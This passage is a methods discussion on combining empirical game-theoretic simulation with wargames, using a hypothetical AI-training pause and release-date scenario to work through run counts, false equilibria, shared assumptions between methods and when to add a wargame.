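
$$\binom{n+k-1}{n} = \binom{8}{4} = 70$$

Each combination needs many runs because luck affects the payoffs. Suppose payoffs vary between runs with a standard deviation of 20, and the researcher wants to detect a difference of 4 between two combinations. For a 95 percent margin of error of 4 on the difference, each combination needs

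$$2 \times \left(\frac{1.96 \times 20}{4}\right)^2 \approx 192 \text{ runs}$$

Even then, a true difference of 4 would produce a statistically significant result only about half the time. Detecting it 80 percent of the time would take 392 runs per combination.

Running each of the 70 combinations 192 times requires 13,440 games. Human players who finished one game every day would need almost 37 years. Computer simulations can also be slow. Wellman and colleagues describe a study of a simulated supply chain in which each run took seven hours of processor time. At that rate, 13,440 runs would keep 100 processors busy for 39 days. The researchers in that study corrected for lucky and unlucky levels of consumer demand, which reduced the amount of simulation they needed by up to half.

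Checking one proposed equilibrium takes much less work than completing the whole table. With four players and five strategies each, the researcher needs to evaluate only the proposed combination and the 16 others in which one player switches to one of its four alternatives.

With too few runs, the analysis can also find equilibria that don't exist. Wellman and colleagues generated 100 random auction games and estimated each with 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 runs per combination. They found many false equilibria at 100 runs and steadily fewer as the number of runs increased.

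The same method can test a change in the rules. In the first supply-chain tournament that researchers studied this way, the competing programs bought far too many parts. The researchers solved the game again at different storage costs and found that higher costs reduced the overbuying, but no reasonable cost stopped it. A government could test whether a larger fine would delay a risky release once developers had changed their strategies in response. But the test would cover only strategies that a person or a search program had written as code.

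### What the researcher gives up

Each combination involves choosing where to spend effort. A wargame produces a detailed account of each decision, but researchers can run only a few. Comparing two versions of the pause game would require 84 games, or about 4,200 hours of players' time. Simple coded strategies can play thousands of games, but they will include a move such as leaving chips in a neutral country only if the programmer thought of it.

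Modelling foresight takes more computation as the number of actors grows. With five strategies, 20 interchangeable players have 10,626 possible combinations of choices, and 100 players have about 4.6 million. This is a practical reason to give foresight to the three developers in the release-date example and simple rules to the public. That division is harder to justify when members of the public can organise, since a union planning a strike may think ahead as carefully as the developers do.

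Making an exercise more realistic can make causes harder to trace, as happened with the Battle Watch. Organisers of Global 21 also tried AI tools that searched the records for important events. According to Compton and colleagues, the tools described the game well but did not reliably identify what mattered, partly because umpires had recorded the same ship under different names. Compton and colleagues recommend giving each unit a single identifier and keeping a timed record that links every decision to its stated reason and its outcome. In the pause game, such a record would show whether North withdrew because of an inspector's report, a roll of the dice or something Cedar said in private.

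A computer can produce runs faster than a person can check them. Spending five minutes on each of 13,440 runs would take 1,120 hours. The researcher can instead inspect a random sample and the runs with the most extreme results. There may not be time even for this during a live game, which is another advantage of preparing a table of probabilities beforehand.

### When agreement between methods means little

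People naturally trust a conclusion more when a model and a wargame both support it. Suppose each method answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70 percent of the time, whichever answer is right. If their mistakes are independent and they agree, the chance that they are right rises to

$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 84\%$$

If every mistake comes from an assumption they share, they always agree, and the chance stays at 70 percent.

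RAND's model assumes that a second country joining the race adds no danger. A designer who had read the model might write in North's briefing that, once South has resumed training, holding back will not make anyone safer. North's players would probably then resume training too. Races would spread in both the model and the wargame, but both results would depend on the same assumption.

To test whether the two methods agree only because they share an assumption, the researcher can change that assumption in only one of them. For example, half the games could use a briefing in which each additional racer increases the danger. If North still resumes training, the players have a reason that the original model didn't include. If North now holds back, the earlier agreement came from the briefing. It also helps if the wargame designer hasn't seen the model's results.

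Researchers who combine methods in sequence may also treat a guess from one stage as a fact in the next. In the release-date example, a small error in the public's first threshold does no harm, because the game has the same equilibrium whether people join at 30 protesters or 35. But if the true figure is 45, two developers will release in January instead of one. A wargame designer who relied on the mistaken result might start the scenario with one system already released and the other two developers committed to July, leaving the players no chance to expose the error.

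Wellman and colleagues distinguish four games that are easy to confuse. The empirical game has payoffs estimated from a limited number of simulator runs. The true game has the payoffs that unlimited runs of the same strategies would give. The base game includes every strategy the simulator allows, and the underlying game is the real situation. More runs bring the empirical game closer to the true game, and adding strategies brings the analysis closer to the base game. Neither corrects a mismatch between the simulator and the real situation, for example if real people don't protest the way simulated people do.

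Small errors in the payoffs can affect the solution. If every estimated payoff is within 2 of its true value, a player at the estimated equilibrium could gain up to 4 by switching strategies. The researcher should therefore pass a range to the next stage instead of a single number, and check whether the conclusion changes across that range. For the release dates, the wargame designer would get two scenarios, one in which the public tolerates a single early release and one in which it tolerates two.

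### Deciding whether to combine methods for the pause

Suppose the question is still whether a right to demand inspections makes the signatories more likely to keep the pause for nine months. The procedure below adds a method only if that method could change the answer.

1. **Try the simplest method first.** The earlier calculations put North's confidence in Cedar at 83 percent after a clean report, against a threshold of 80 percent for holding back. The model therefore suggests that inspections could work, but only just.
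2. **Find the missing fact that could reverse the answer.** Here it is how far a clean report would reassure real people. If North's players were only 70 percent confident after reading it, they would be below the threshold. The model can't settle this, so a wargame is worth adding.
3. **Test anything else at its extremes.** The researcher could assume first that the public ignores accusations of cheating, and then that public anger forces a government to withdraw after any accusation. If inspections help in both cases, a simulated public is unnecessary. If they help only in the first, the public's reaction matters enough to study.
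4. **Use the loosest connection that will work.** Engineers can give the umpire a table of detection probabilities, so there is no need to connect a simulation to the game while people are playing. The model's contribution is one extra question for North's players, who estimate the chance that Cedar is cheating before and after each inspection.
5. **Compare the cost with that of more runs.** Empirical game-theoretic analysis with five coded strategies for each of the five parties would require 3,125 combinations, or 600,000 runs at 192 each. Treating the two governments as interchangeable, and likewise the three developers, would reduce the number of combinations to 525, but North suspects Cedar and not Alder, so this would remove the problem under study. Another 20 wargames would probably be more useful.
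6. **Decide in advance how to respond to disagreement.** If North's players are 90 percent confident after a clean report but resume training anyway, the researcher should ask them why before adjusting any numbers. They may fear losing an election, or they may have noticed that the umpire had booked the room for only one more turn.
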